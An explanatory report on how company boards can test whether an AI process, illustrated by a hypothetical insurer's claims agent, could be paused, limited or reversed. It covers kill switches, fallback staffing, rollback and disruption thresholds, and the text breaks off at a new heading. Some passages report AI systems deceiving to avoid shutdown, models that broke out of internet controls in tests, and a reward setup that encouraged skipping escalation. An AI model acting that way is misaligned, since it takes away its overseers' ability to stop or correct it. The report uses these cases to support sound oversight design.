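# How boards can test whether an AI process could be paused, limited or reversed without major disruption

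## What is a board checking when it asks whether an AI process can be stopped?

Companies and public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, screening job applicants or paying insurance claims. An AI process is work in which an AI system decides or acts, together with the people, data, suppliers and software around it. Once an organisation relies on such a process, stopping it can leave customers waiting and reduce revenue, and the people who once did the work may have left. A board therefore has reason to find out in advance whether the organisation can still stop the process without too much disruption. An AI process is governable if named people can pause, limit or reverse it while disruption stays below thresholds the board has set.

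A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent that assesses and pays 4,000 claims a day and could handle 5,000. If the agent stopped, staff reassigned from other work could handle 1,000 a day, so each day of a complete stop would leave 3,000 claims undecided. The insurer can switch the agent off, but its board needs to know whether the company could manage the consequences.

### Oversight and management

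A board guides an organisation's strategy and monitors the executives who carry it out. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, says a board's tasks include overseeing risk management, which means specifying "the types and degree of risk that a company is willing to accept". The division of labour is similar whether executives and outside directors sit on a single board, as in some countries, or a supervisory board sits above a separate management board, as in others. At the insurer, managers choose the agent, watch its error rate and switch it off when something goes wrong. Directors decide how long customers may wait for their money if the agent is switched off, and check that managers can keep within that limit.

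A director might fairly object that stopping software is a job for the technology department. Few directors know how the agent works, and a board is too slow for an emergency. If it takes a day to convene, the agent pays another 4,000 claims in that time. Directors who get involved may also do it badly. *The AI reckoning*, a McKinsey paper that drew on interviews with directors from 75 boards, concluded that oversight becomes "either superficial or paralyzing" when board and management do not agree on the company's approach to AI.

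The objection is right about who should stop the process, but it does not apply to earlier decisions about how much disruption to accept, who has authority to order a stop, and whether to pay for spare staff who may never be needed. Directors are accountable for these choices about risk and money. British financial regulation already divides the work this way. Under *Operational resilience* (2021), which sets out the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations of banks and insurers, a board must approve the firm's list of important services and the maximum disruption allowed for each. Individual directors need not be technical experts, but together they must know enough to challenge the executives. *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026*, in the magazine Corporate Board Member, makes the same distinction for AI, reporting that boards do not want to manage models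 but do want assurance that management knows how to intervene.

Leaving the matter entirely to managers also carries a risk. Board Agenda's *How to avoid an AI failure* (2026) describes boards that remain formally accountable for a running AI system but have only a limited grasp of its assumptions and trade-offs. If the system then causes harm, Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, an article for the US directors' association NACD, expects outsiders to ask why the board let the system act as it did. They may not ask how quickly the company responded.

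### Why switching off a model does not stop a process

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Given a claim form, it only returns an output, such as a suggested payment. An agent is a model with software that lets it act over several steps, such as opening the customer's policy, checking photographs of the damage and ordering a payment. The AI process is broader than either, and at the insurer it also includes the website that receives claims, the bank that makes the payments, the staff who handle complaints and the contract with the model's supplier.

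Suppose the insurer switches off the model at noon. Payment orders the agent sent to the bank at 11:58 will still go through unless someone recalls them. These are in-flight actions, meaning actions the AI has started or passed to another system but that are not yet complete. Last week's wrong refusals will also still stand. If the surrounding software switches to a backup model whenever the main one fails to respond, new payments may not stop at all. If they do stop, claims will keep arriving with nobody yet deciding them.

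Rules and guidance on AI tend to focus on the AI system and how to stop it. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. An engineer could reasonably report that the insurer's agent had halted safely even though 3,000 more claimants were joining the queue each day.

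*Manage*, part of a playbook of suggestions for handling AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to the board's concern. It covers removing a model, a component or a whole system from operation, temporarily or permanently. It recommends procedures that limit disruption, including backup systems, and a study of the upstream and downstream effects. *Who Can Stop An AI-Driven Business Decision*, a column in The Free Press Journal, is about who has the authority, evidence and operational capability to stop the business process itself before an uncertain output causes harm.

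### The working vocabulary

Pausing an AI process means stopping it from taking new actions, with the intention of possibly restarting it. Limiting it means letting it continue with less authority, volume, speed or scope. The insurer might allow the agent to pay only small claims, or have it recommend payments for a person to approve. Reversing it means undoing what it has done, or returning its work to the earlier way of doing it. The insurer might reopen claims that the agent wrongly refused, or give the job back to human assessors. These are working definitions, not taken from a standard. We separate them because an organisation can be good at one and very bad at another. For example, the insurer might pause the agent in a minute but never recover a mistaken payment that the customer has spent.

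The fallback is the people, simpler software or other model that does the work while the AI process is stopped. At the insurer, it is the reassigned staff, who cover a quarter of the normal volume while their usual work goes undone. A disruption threshold is a level of operational, financial or political harm, set in advance, above which a stop counts as causing major disruption. It might be the maximum number of days a claimant waits for a decision. Without a threshold, no test can fail, because managers can call any backlog manageable once they have seen it.

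In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. NIST's glossary entry *tabletop exercise*, written with computer emergencies in mind, describes a facilitator presenting a scenario and asking participants what they would do in their own roles. The exercise is cheap and can quickly reveal that two executives each believe the other has the authority to stop the agent. But it cannot establish that the reassigned staff would get through 1,000 claims a day. That requires a live test, in which the organisation actually stops, restricts or rolls back all or part of the AI process.

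### How dependence builds up

Organisations usually become dependent on AI through everyday use, without deciding to. An August 2026 article by the risk consultancy Control Risks calls this "silent dependency". Developers write code with AI, customer teams draft replies with it, and risk teams use it to summarise evidence. The organisation gets faster, but gradually loses track of where judgement has moved and which activities would slow down or fail without AI.

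The insurer could have reached its present position this way. At first the agent summarised claim files for human assessors. Then it suggested an amount, and the assessors found the suggestions sound and approved nearly all of them. Managers let it pay small claims unaided, then larger ones, and stopped replacing assessors who left. Every step was sensible and probably saved money, but no one ever asked the board to agree that the company would be unable to process its claims without the agent.

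Control Risks separates AI that supports work, such as a tool that summarises documents, from AI that acts within it, such as a tool that updates records or triggers other systems. Both create exposure, but the second kind has authority to act, so leaders need to know what it can change, how fast its actions spread and whether anyone can contain them. In the firm's example, a software company was piloting AI in customer service. The developers had designed the model to be rewarded for speed, which it could also achieve by failing to pass difficult cases to a person or by becoming too persuasive. The chief technology officer paused the pilot before giving the model more autonomy. The example is useful on incentives but less so on stopping an AI process, because a pause causes the least disruption during a pilot.

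Control Risks proposes four questions as a quick check for leaders: can the organisation see the AI, stop it, reverse it and substitute it? A "no" suggests that the AI is more deeply embedded than the organisation's controls can support. The insurer knows where its agent works and can turn it off. Whether it can reverse what the agent has done depends on the action, since a wrongly refused claim is easier to put right than a wrongly paid one. It can substitute a quarter of the agent's work, and whether that is enough depends on how long the stop lasts. The four questions help identify processes that deserve a proper test, but they cannot replace that test because they contain no quantities. Control Risks also sells advice on resilience, and it supports its account with experience of clients, without data on how common silent dependency is. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown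 plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, which suggests that many organisations have not checked.

People's skills can fade as headcount falls. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about chemical plants, defines real fallback as having explicit triggers, a known person who can shut the AI off, a drilled procedure, and leaders who have watched their teams manage without the AI. A written assumption that staff will "just switch to manual" does not qualify. The post's evidence on lost skills comes mainly from aviation and medicine, and it acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect of AI across the petrochemical industry. Still, it gives the insurer's directors a reason to ask when the reassigned staff last assessed a claim.

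The worry also applies to society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to heed them. If AI takes over the work, both forms of influence weaken, even if no AI system seizes power. Competition between firms drives much of this. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind rivals that give AI more authority, and companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing politics and culture. The paper concludes that humans could permanently lose control, and plausibly go extinct. It describes a chain of mechanisms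 without measuring them, and its conclusion depends heavily on its view that people who noticed the change would probably not coordinate to stop it. For a single board, the more modest lesson is that a well-run firm can lose the ability to stop its AI through a series of commercially sound decisions, and that a firm that keeps the ability may still not dare to use it while its competitors carry on.

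### Where the test comes from, and whether a standard exists

Much of the method predates AI. Business continuity planning, which prepares organisations for fires, floods and failed suppliers, has long used tabletop exercises. The risk-management group Shared Assessments, adapting a handbook for US bank examiners, defines these exercises as a way to validate parts of a continuity plan. In finance, the Prudential Regulation Authority's operational resilience rules require firms to set an impact tolerance for every important service. This is the maximum tolerable disruption, stated as a length of time and, where useful, in other units. Firms must set it on the assumption that a disruption will happen, however unlikely it seems. Work on human oversight of AI adds the idea that a person should be able to intervene in a system while it is running.

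A test of stopping an AI process has to cover the decision to stop as well as the recovery afterwards. After a flood, everyone agrees that the system is down. An AI model can also become unavailable while people are relying on it, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. The harder case for a board is an agent that is still handling most claims correctly when someone has to decide, on partial evidence, whether to stop it. The Prudential Regulation Authority allows that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot vouch for the underlying data.

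No standards body or regulator appears to have published such a test. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, as quoted in NIST's *The AI Standards Landscape* (2026). The nearest candidate is the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, which treats control as something engineers can test and recognises a cost of control, made up of the resources spent and the side effects of intervening. But its subject is the AI system, so an insurer whose agent obeyed every command could satisfy it even with no assessors left to take over. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) applies software-testing methods to AI, which is even further from the board's question. NIST's playbook does address continuity of operations, but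 NIST describes its suggestions as voluntary, says the playbook is not a checklist, and is revising the framework on which it is based.

Ready-made exercises also exist, but they focus on things other than stopping the AI. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) provides hour-long tabletop sessions for three to five people, including board members, with new information released in stages to raise the pressure. Its scenarios are a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool suspected of discrimination, and a grant application with false citations. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour exercise about a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) offers an hour of role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes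 setting.

The forum post on chemical plants comes closest to this kind of test. It proposes testing whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week, and measuring how long people need to regain safe manual control. However, it is only a proposal, and its one worked exercise is hypothetical. To test its own organisation, a board has to assemble a test from these parts and choose its own pass mark, so a pass at one insurer is no evidence about another.

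## What has to happen for an AI process to be paused, limited or reversed?

Suppose a software update at 9:00 on a Monday introduces a fault into the insurer's claims agent. On some policies the agent no longer subtracts the excess, the first part of a loss that the customer has agreed to bear, so it pays those customers too much. It handles every other claim correctly. The insurer could pause the agent, limit it or reverse what it has done. Each option takes several operations by different people and systems, and rehearsing the off switch would cover only one or two of those operations.

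### Pausing the agent

A pause starts when someone notices the fault. The agent's reports are little help because they rest on the same mistaken reading of the policy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in May 2026, recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. At the insurer, a monitor might compare today's average payment with last month's. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, thinks detecting a problem is harder than stopping the agent. A team has to identify which agent to stop in time, and prove afterwards what that agent did.

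Someone then has to decide what to do, and the agent usually keeps working in the meantime. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which only 11% had automatic blocking for agents that exceed their task. Another 38% hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% only record it. Automatic blocking is faster, but it also stops legitimate work whenever the alarm is false.

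The AI company OpenAI has tried two ways around this. The first, according to an opinion article in Gulf News, applies to its most severe alerts. OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a pause follows even if nobody makes a decision. The second is to pause only a small part of the activity. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a single session, which the user can resume if the alarm was false. The insurer could similarly hold one suspicious claim and let the other 3,999 proceed. For a wider stop, it needs someone who can act "immediately, without a meeting", as Harshil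 Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx puts it in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

Once the order comes, engineers block new actions. They end the running program and prevent it from starting again, since other software may relaunch it automatically. The security company CrowdStrike sells a "kill switch" with separate functions for ending an agent, blocking its relaunch and cutting its network access, according to Cybernews. The insurer's engineers would also have to disable any backup model. New claims should keep entering a queue so that none go missing.

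Next, engineers revoke the agent's credentials, the keys and logged-in sessions that let it into other systems. Changing a password may not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check permissions only at start-up, so an old "allow" decision stays in force. A payment session the agent opened at 9:00 could still work after a password change at 15:00. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk. The agent also needs its own identity. If it works through an employee's account, revoking access locks out that employee, whom the insurer may need to take over the claims. Some agents create others to do parts of a task, so engineers need an up-to-date register of every agent to compare with what is running.

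Staff still have to find actions already in progress, such as payment instructions that the bank's software will carry out even if the agent no longer exists. Gulf News advises businesses to check whether such a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. If the payment is waiting in the insurer's own system, staff can delete it. If the bank has accepted it but not yet executed it, they can ask the bank to cancel it. If it has been completed, they have to try to reverse it. Staff also need to check for letters at the printer and instructions to repair garages.

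An abrupt stop can also leave work half done, as the security company Check Point stresses in *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. The agent might have marked a claim as settled but not yet ordered the payment, so the claimant would appear neither in the queue nor among the payments. Staff therefore need a list of every task the agent had open when it stopped.

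The fallback can then start. The reassigned staff need working logins, the queue, the half-finished files and clear instructions on which of the agent's earlier decisions they may trust. How much work they can absorb depends on how much disruption the board will accept.

Finally, someone has to confirm that nothing is still running. Gulf News warns that a dashboard showing no activity is weak evidence, because connected services may still be processing earlier instructions. The insurer can check more reliably by asking the bank for every instruction it received after the stop and looking for later changes in the customer database. Staff need to finish these checks before restarting the agent, because if they don't know which payments went through, the agent may pay some customers twice.

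### Why the stop cannot rely on the agent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this can fail. An agent in the middle of a task may not process a new message until it has finished. On long tasks, the software also compresses earlier text to save space and may lose an important constraint. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raises the second problem in its interim advice of August 2026, which tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes that advice in detail.

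An agent may also resist being stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate says some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown. In tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gulf News points out that these were research models with reduced safeguards and that customer data was unaffected. The incident is therefore limited evidence about a commercial claims agent. But the insurer still has little reason to build a stop that relies on the agent's cooperation, because one that works without it will also work on an agent that is merely faulty.

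The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than ending the agent's program. The NCSC wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. The agent needs the model to choose its next step and the network to send a payment order. Because agents might find and exploit weaknesses in these controls too, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

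A test should look for the side effects of outside controls. If the insurer's customer chat service uses the same model connection, cutting that connection also stops the chat service. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises this risk for critical services, and also the question of whether the supplier or the customer's technology chief would activate the switch.

### Four times to measure

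A pause involves four lengths of time, and a board can ask managers to measure each one separately. The definitions below are working definitions, since no standard appears to set them, and the insurer's figures are invented.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A first warning reaches any person or monitoring system | Someone with authority orders the stop | 6 hours |
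| Time to halt | The order | The agent takes its last new action | 1 minute |
| Time to fallback | The order | The fallback reaches its planned rate of work | 2 days |
| Time to repair | The order | Staff have corrected the wrong actions as far as they can | 30 days |

The agent works around the clock at about 167 claims an hour, so it handled 1,000 claims during the six hours people spent deciding. A manager could still truthfully tell the board that the company can stop the agent in a minute. Halving the time to decide would spare the insurer 500 claims, compared with one or two from halving the time to halt.

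The other two times are longer. Nobody decides any claims for two days after the order, so 8,000 pile up. If the staff had started at once at their planned 1,000 a day, the backlog would have been 6,000. Repair takes 30 days because assessors must recheck all 1,000 claims to find the wrong ones. At 100 a day, this takes ten working days, and customers then need time to answer requests for repayment. These assessors may well be the same people the insurer has counted as its fallback, and they cannot do both jobs at once.

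The time to decide starts at the first warning, whether or not anyone reads it, so that a company cannot improve its result by ignoring alerts. None of the measured times include the period when a fault runs without producing a warning, so directors have to ask about that delay separately.

### Limiting the agent

A limit keeps some of the agent's work going while staff investigate. Different limits preserve different amounts of work and catch different errors.

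In the tightest arrangement that still lets the agent act, the agent prepares each payment and a person releases it. The NCSC calls this having a human in the loop, as opposed to on the loop, where a person watches and can intervene, or out of the loop, where nobody reviews the agent's work. Approval preserves the agent's reading and arithmetic but uses a lot of staff time. At one minute each, 4,000 claims take 67 hours, or a full working day for about ten people, and a reviewer with one minute could easily overlook a missing excess. At ten minutes each, the insurer would need nearly a hundred reviewers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which reports on the joint guidance, lists actions that occur faster than people can review them among the dangers of agents.

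Capping the value of claims the agent can pay is cheaper. Suppose three-quarters of claims are for less than £500 and the agent may pay only those. It keeps 3,000 claims a day and sends 1,000 to staff, which is the most they can handle. The cap limits the loss on any single claim, but small errors can still add up. If the agent fails to deduct a £100 excess from one in ten of its claims, the insurer overpays £30,000 a day.

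A cap on volume limits the total instead. At 500 claims a day, the same error would cost £5,000, but most customers would have to wait. Narrowing the scope to exclude the affected policies would be better than either, but on Monday morning the insurer does not know which policies those are. It could also slow the agent down by holding every payment for 24 hours before it reaches the bank. Customers would wait a day longer, but a later pause could still stop the last day's mistaken payments.

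With read-only access, the agent can still give staff some help by opening and summarising files, but it cannot change a record or order a payment. The number of cases handled falls to what people can decide themselves, and the original error can continue if an assessor copies a wrong excess from the agent's summary.

Software outside the agent has to enforce whichever limit the insurer picks. The agent may misread or lose the £500 cap in its instructions, but the payment system can still enforce it by rejecting larger amounts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and says agents must not be able to change their own permissions. Designers or operators, not the agent, should also decide which actions need human approval.

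Some newer methods limit an agent one action at a time. Check Point proposes comparing each planned action with the agent's original task, blocking unsafe actions and offering a safe alternative. ETN reports that in Check Point's experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. Check Point sells security products, and the results come from a research setting. The company still wants an immediate automatic stop for any agent that an attacker has taken over. It also warns that users find ways around controls that interrupt work too readily, which is a practical reason to have limits as well as an off switch.

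Organisations can combine these measures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets out six interventions: pause, modify, narrow, escalate, defer and rollback. One intervention can lead to another. The insurer's software might escalate a large payment to a manager, who then narrows the agent's authority. Or it might defer the payment and roll it back if no answer comes in time. The paper argues that its scheme covers every pattern of intervention seen in practice, but acknowledges that it does not formally prove this.

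The joint guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, increasing their autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. An agent that pays large claims on its own probably already falls outside that advice. But if the insurer increased the agent's autonomy in stages, it can return to the limits it used earlier, provided that each earlier stage still works.

### Reversing what the agent has done

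Suppliers may offer "rollback", but the word covers very different abilities. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's working memory, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the outside world, only some of which can be undone. Existing tools mostly deal with the agent's side. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes systems that restore the files and running programs in an agent's own computing environment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that rollback of outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer than other kinds. Two widely used benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent acted correctly but do not score whether a wrong action could be traced and undone.

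For the insurer, a full reversal involves restoring an earlier version of the agent, correcting records, compensating customers and, if it abandons the agent, rebuilding the human process. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping versions so that operators can return a system to "known-good" behaviour. Restoring a version can be harder than it sounds, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, permissions and connections to other software. If Monday's update also changed how the policy database stores the excess, last week's agent may misread it in a new way.

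### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 shows how badly a restoration can go, although no AI was involved. Knight was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and one of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reconstructs what happened.

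In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag, a marker attached to orders, that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not retest the rest.

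From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit.

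Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the program was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread to every server.

The earlier state had been safe only while no order carried the flag, but the team had assumed that it was safe and that the most recent change was the cause. If Knight had disconnected from the market first, it would have missed some trading, but its losses would have stopped growing while people investigated. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013), and neither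 admitted nor denied most of the findings.

A claims agent would lose money far more slowly, but its engineers could make the same mistake. They can avoid it by pausing the agent first, running the earlier version in isolation on a sample of recent claims, and reconnecting it only if the results are right. Tests also need to be ended carefully. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and one trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

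### Correcting records and compensating people

Restoring the agent does not correct the 1,000 claims it handled on Monday. To correct them, the insurer needs a record of what the agent did, and that record can be made only while the agent is working. *Always-On Agents* found that most of the systems it surveyed kept no such record, so their operators could not identify which decisions needed repair. If the insurer logs which version of the agent handled each claim, staff can list the suspect claims in minutes. Otherwise they may have to recheck every claim handled since a date they can only guess.

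Software can automate part of the correction. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that borrow the "saga" pattern from 1980s database research. They split a long task into steps and give each step a compensating action that offsets it. Suppose the agent approves a claim, updates the customer's record, orders a payment and sends a letter. If something goes wrong, the software works backwards: it sends a correction, requests the money back, restores the record and withdraws the approval. One such system, SagaLLM, prepares the compensating actions before the work begins. *POLAR* objects that operators of existing systems can audit a recovery only after it has run. That would matter to an insurer about to send a thousand repayment requests. The customer will also still have read the first letter, because a compensating action offsets a step without erasing it.

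The insurer has to handle each affected customer's case individually. It can ask overpaid customers for the difference or let them keep it. If the agent wrongly refused a claim, the insurer owes the customer the money, and perhaps the cost of a loan they took out while they waited. *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much. By that definition, many of Monday's payments are already irreversible, because recovering £100 from a reluctant customer can easily cost more than £100.

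Some effects cannot be undone. Someone left without a car may have lost their job. A claimant who accepted too low a settlement may have scrapped the damaged car, so nobody can reassess it. If the agent sent medical details to the wrong address, the recipient has seen them. A deleted record cannot be recovered if there is no backup.

Returning the work to people is the slowest of the four jobs. The reassigned staff can cover a quarter of the volume for a while, but to return to human assessment permanently, the insurer would have to hire and train another three people for each of them and restore the forms, software and approval rules they used. That would take many months, whereas the insurer could restore last week's version of the agent in an afternoon.

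Because so much cannot be undone later, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to classify an agent's actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would have serious consequences. It also advises them to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. The insurer might let the agent approve claims by itself but have a person confirm every refusal, or it might keep the 24-hour hold on payments permanently.

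## When is the operational or financial disruption too great?

Suppose the insurer stops its claims agent for three days and customers complain. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a major disruption unless the board has defined "major" by a measurable limit, such as "no claimant waits more than five days for a decision".

### Impact tolerance and recovery time

Boards can use two existing measures to judge disruption. A recovery time objective is the time within which technicians aim to restore a system after it fails. The Prudential Regulation Authority's impact tolerance limits disruption to the whole service. If the insurer's agent crashes and technicians restore it in three hours, they meet a four-hour objective, but claimants will still be waiting in the queue that built up. The impact tolerance covers that wait too, so the objective has to be shorter than the tolerance.

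The two measures differ more when the insurer stops the agent on purpose. A recovery time objective assumes that everyone wants the system back as soon as possible. An insurer that has paused its agent for overpaying customers doesn't want it back until engineers have found the fault, and no one can promise how long that will take. The insurer can plan only for the recovery time of the fallback, which takes two days to reach its working rate.

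A board can start choosing a tolerance by looking at what happens to people while they wait. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2021), a document for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, distinguishes inconvenience, which is short and has no adverse financial impact, from harm, which includes long disruption and financial damage that the firm can still put right. The tolerance arguably belongs at the point where the firm can no longer put things right. A customer who waits a week to be paid for a broken phone has reason to complain, but a family that cannot afford a hotel after a flood needs the money that night. The insurer might therefore allow one day for emergency housing and five days for everything else. The Association also suggests adding the percentage of customers affected, since a delay for 12,000 people is more serious than the same delay for twelve.

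A time limit does not catch one kind of failure that is common in AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a bank's model for scoring loan applications. After the bank starts lending to a new type of customer, the scores become steadily less accurate, but the model still scores every application on time and so stays within a time-based tolerance. Shelby proposes that firms also set tolerances for correctness, deciding in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed.

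The insurer's board would then have two limits. The first might be an error rate of 2% in a daily sample of payments, above which staff would treat the agent as failed and consider stopping it. The second is the five-day wait, which limits how long they can keep it stopped. Shelby acknowledges that the error rate is hard to monitor when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

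### The EU's definition of a major incident

EU law already sets numerical thresholds for what counts as "major". The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures at financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents are serious enough to report. An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of the thresholds below. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses also counts as major by itself. The last column applies the thresholds to a complete stop of the insurer's agent, assuming that the staff start work at once.

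| Measure | EU threshold | Insurer's agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Over 10% of those using the service, or over 100,000 | Depends on how many have open claims |
| Transactions | Over 10% of the daily average, by number or value | Crossed after about 3 hours |
| Time | Incident over 24 hours, or over 2 hours' downtime for technology that supports critical functions | Crossed after 2 hours |
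| Cost | Over €100,000 | Crossed within days |
| Geography | Two or more EU countries | Depends on where it sells policies |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance | Not crossed by the stop itself |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulation, or a material loss of customers | Likely in a long stop |

With the agent off, 125 claims an hour go undecided. After little more than three hours the backlog would reach 400, a tenth of the daily average, and the insurer would have a major incident. That is reasonable for a reporting rule, because a supervisor wants to hear about trouble early. It would be far too strict as a limit on the disruption the company may tolerate, because a board that adopted these numbers unchanged could not pause the agent for an afternoon without failing its own test.

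A board can learn more from how the Commission built the thresholds than from their levels. The Commission combined a percentage with an absolute number, because 5% of customers at a very large firm can still be a great many people. It also made firms add up incidents that recur within six months and appear to have the same cause. A board could likewise count three one-day pauses for the same fault as one three-day pause, so that managers couldn't stay under the limit by restarting the agent too early each time.

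The Commission also counts downtime as lasting until the firm has delivered any work the failure delayed, even if the system came back days earlier. This matters for any process with a queue.

### How long the queue can grow

A little arithmetic gives the length of that delay. Suppose *L* claims arrive each day, the fallback handles *m* a day, and the pause lasts *T* days. The backlog at the end of the pause is

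(*L* − *m*) × *T*.

For the insurer, *L* is 4,000 and *m* is 1,000, so a three-day pause leaves 9,000 undecided claims.

The longest wait is shorter than the pause if staff take claims in order of arrival. By the end of the pause they have decided *mT* claims. The last of these arrived *mT*/*L* days after the pause began, so that claimant waited

*T* × (1 − *m*/*L*).

At the insurer this is three-quarters of three days, or 2.25 days. Everyone further back in the queue waits less, provided that the restarted process works faster than new claims arrive. The agent can handle 5,000 claims a day and the staff can stay on to handle another 1,000, so the capacity after restart, *c*, is 6,000. The backlog then clears in

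(*L* − *m*) × *T* / (*c* − *L*)

days, which is 9,000 divided by 2,000, or 4.5 days. By the Commission's method of counting, the three-day pause causes 7.5 days of downtime. If the staff returned to their usual jobs at once, catching up would take nine days. An agent with no spare capacity would never catch up by itself.

The board can also use its limit on waiting times to calculate how long a pause can last. If no claimant may wait more than five days, the longest permissible pause is 5 / (1 − *m*/*L*) days.

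| Claims the fallback handles each day | Longest pause within a five-day wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 days |
| 500 | 5.7 days |
| 1,000 | 6.7 days |
| 2,000 | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 20 days |
| 4,000 | No limit |

The present fallback gives the insurer only 1.7 days more than having none. If staff lost half their speed through lack of practice, the insurer would lose one of those days. Extra capacity adds more time as the fallback gets larger, since going from 2,000 to 3,000 claims a day doubles the permissible pause.

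The bottom row also shows why a permanent return to human work is much harder than a pause. While *m* is below *L*, the queue grows every day, and waits will eventually exceed any limit. To give up the agent for good, the insurer needs people or other software to handle all 4,000 claims, and somewhat more than that until they clear the backlog.

A test should check the assumptions behind these results. The formulas are based on staff working at full rate from the first minute, but the insurer's staff need two days to start. With that delay, a three-day pause leaves a backlog of 11,000 claims and a longest wait of 2.75 days, and the longest permissible pause falls from 6.7 days to six. The longest wait also depends on the order in which staff handle claims. If they take the easiest or newest first, a claimant may wait until the whole backlog has cleared, 7.5 days after the pause began.

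If 200 claims a day concern emergency housing, staff can decide all of them on the day they arrive and still have time for 800 others. Putting these urgent claims first shortens the longest permissible pause for the remaining claimants only slightly, from 6.7 days to about 6.3. This works only if staff can identify the urgent claims without the agent.

### Whether the fallback still has the skill

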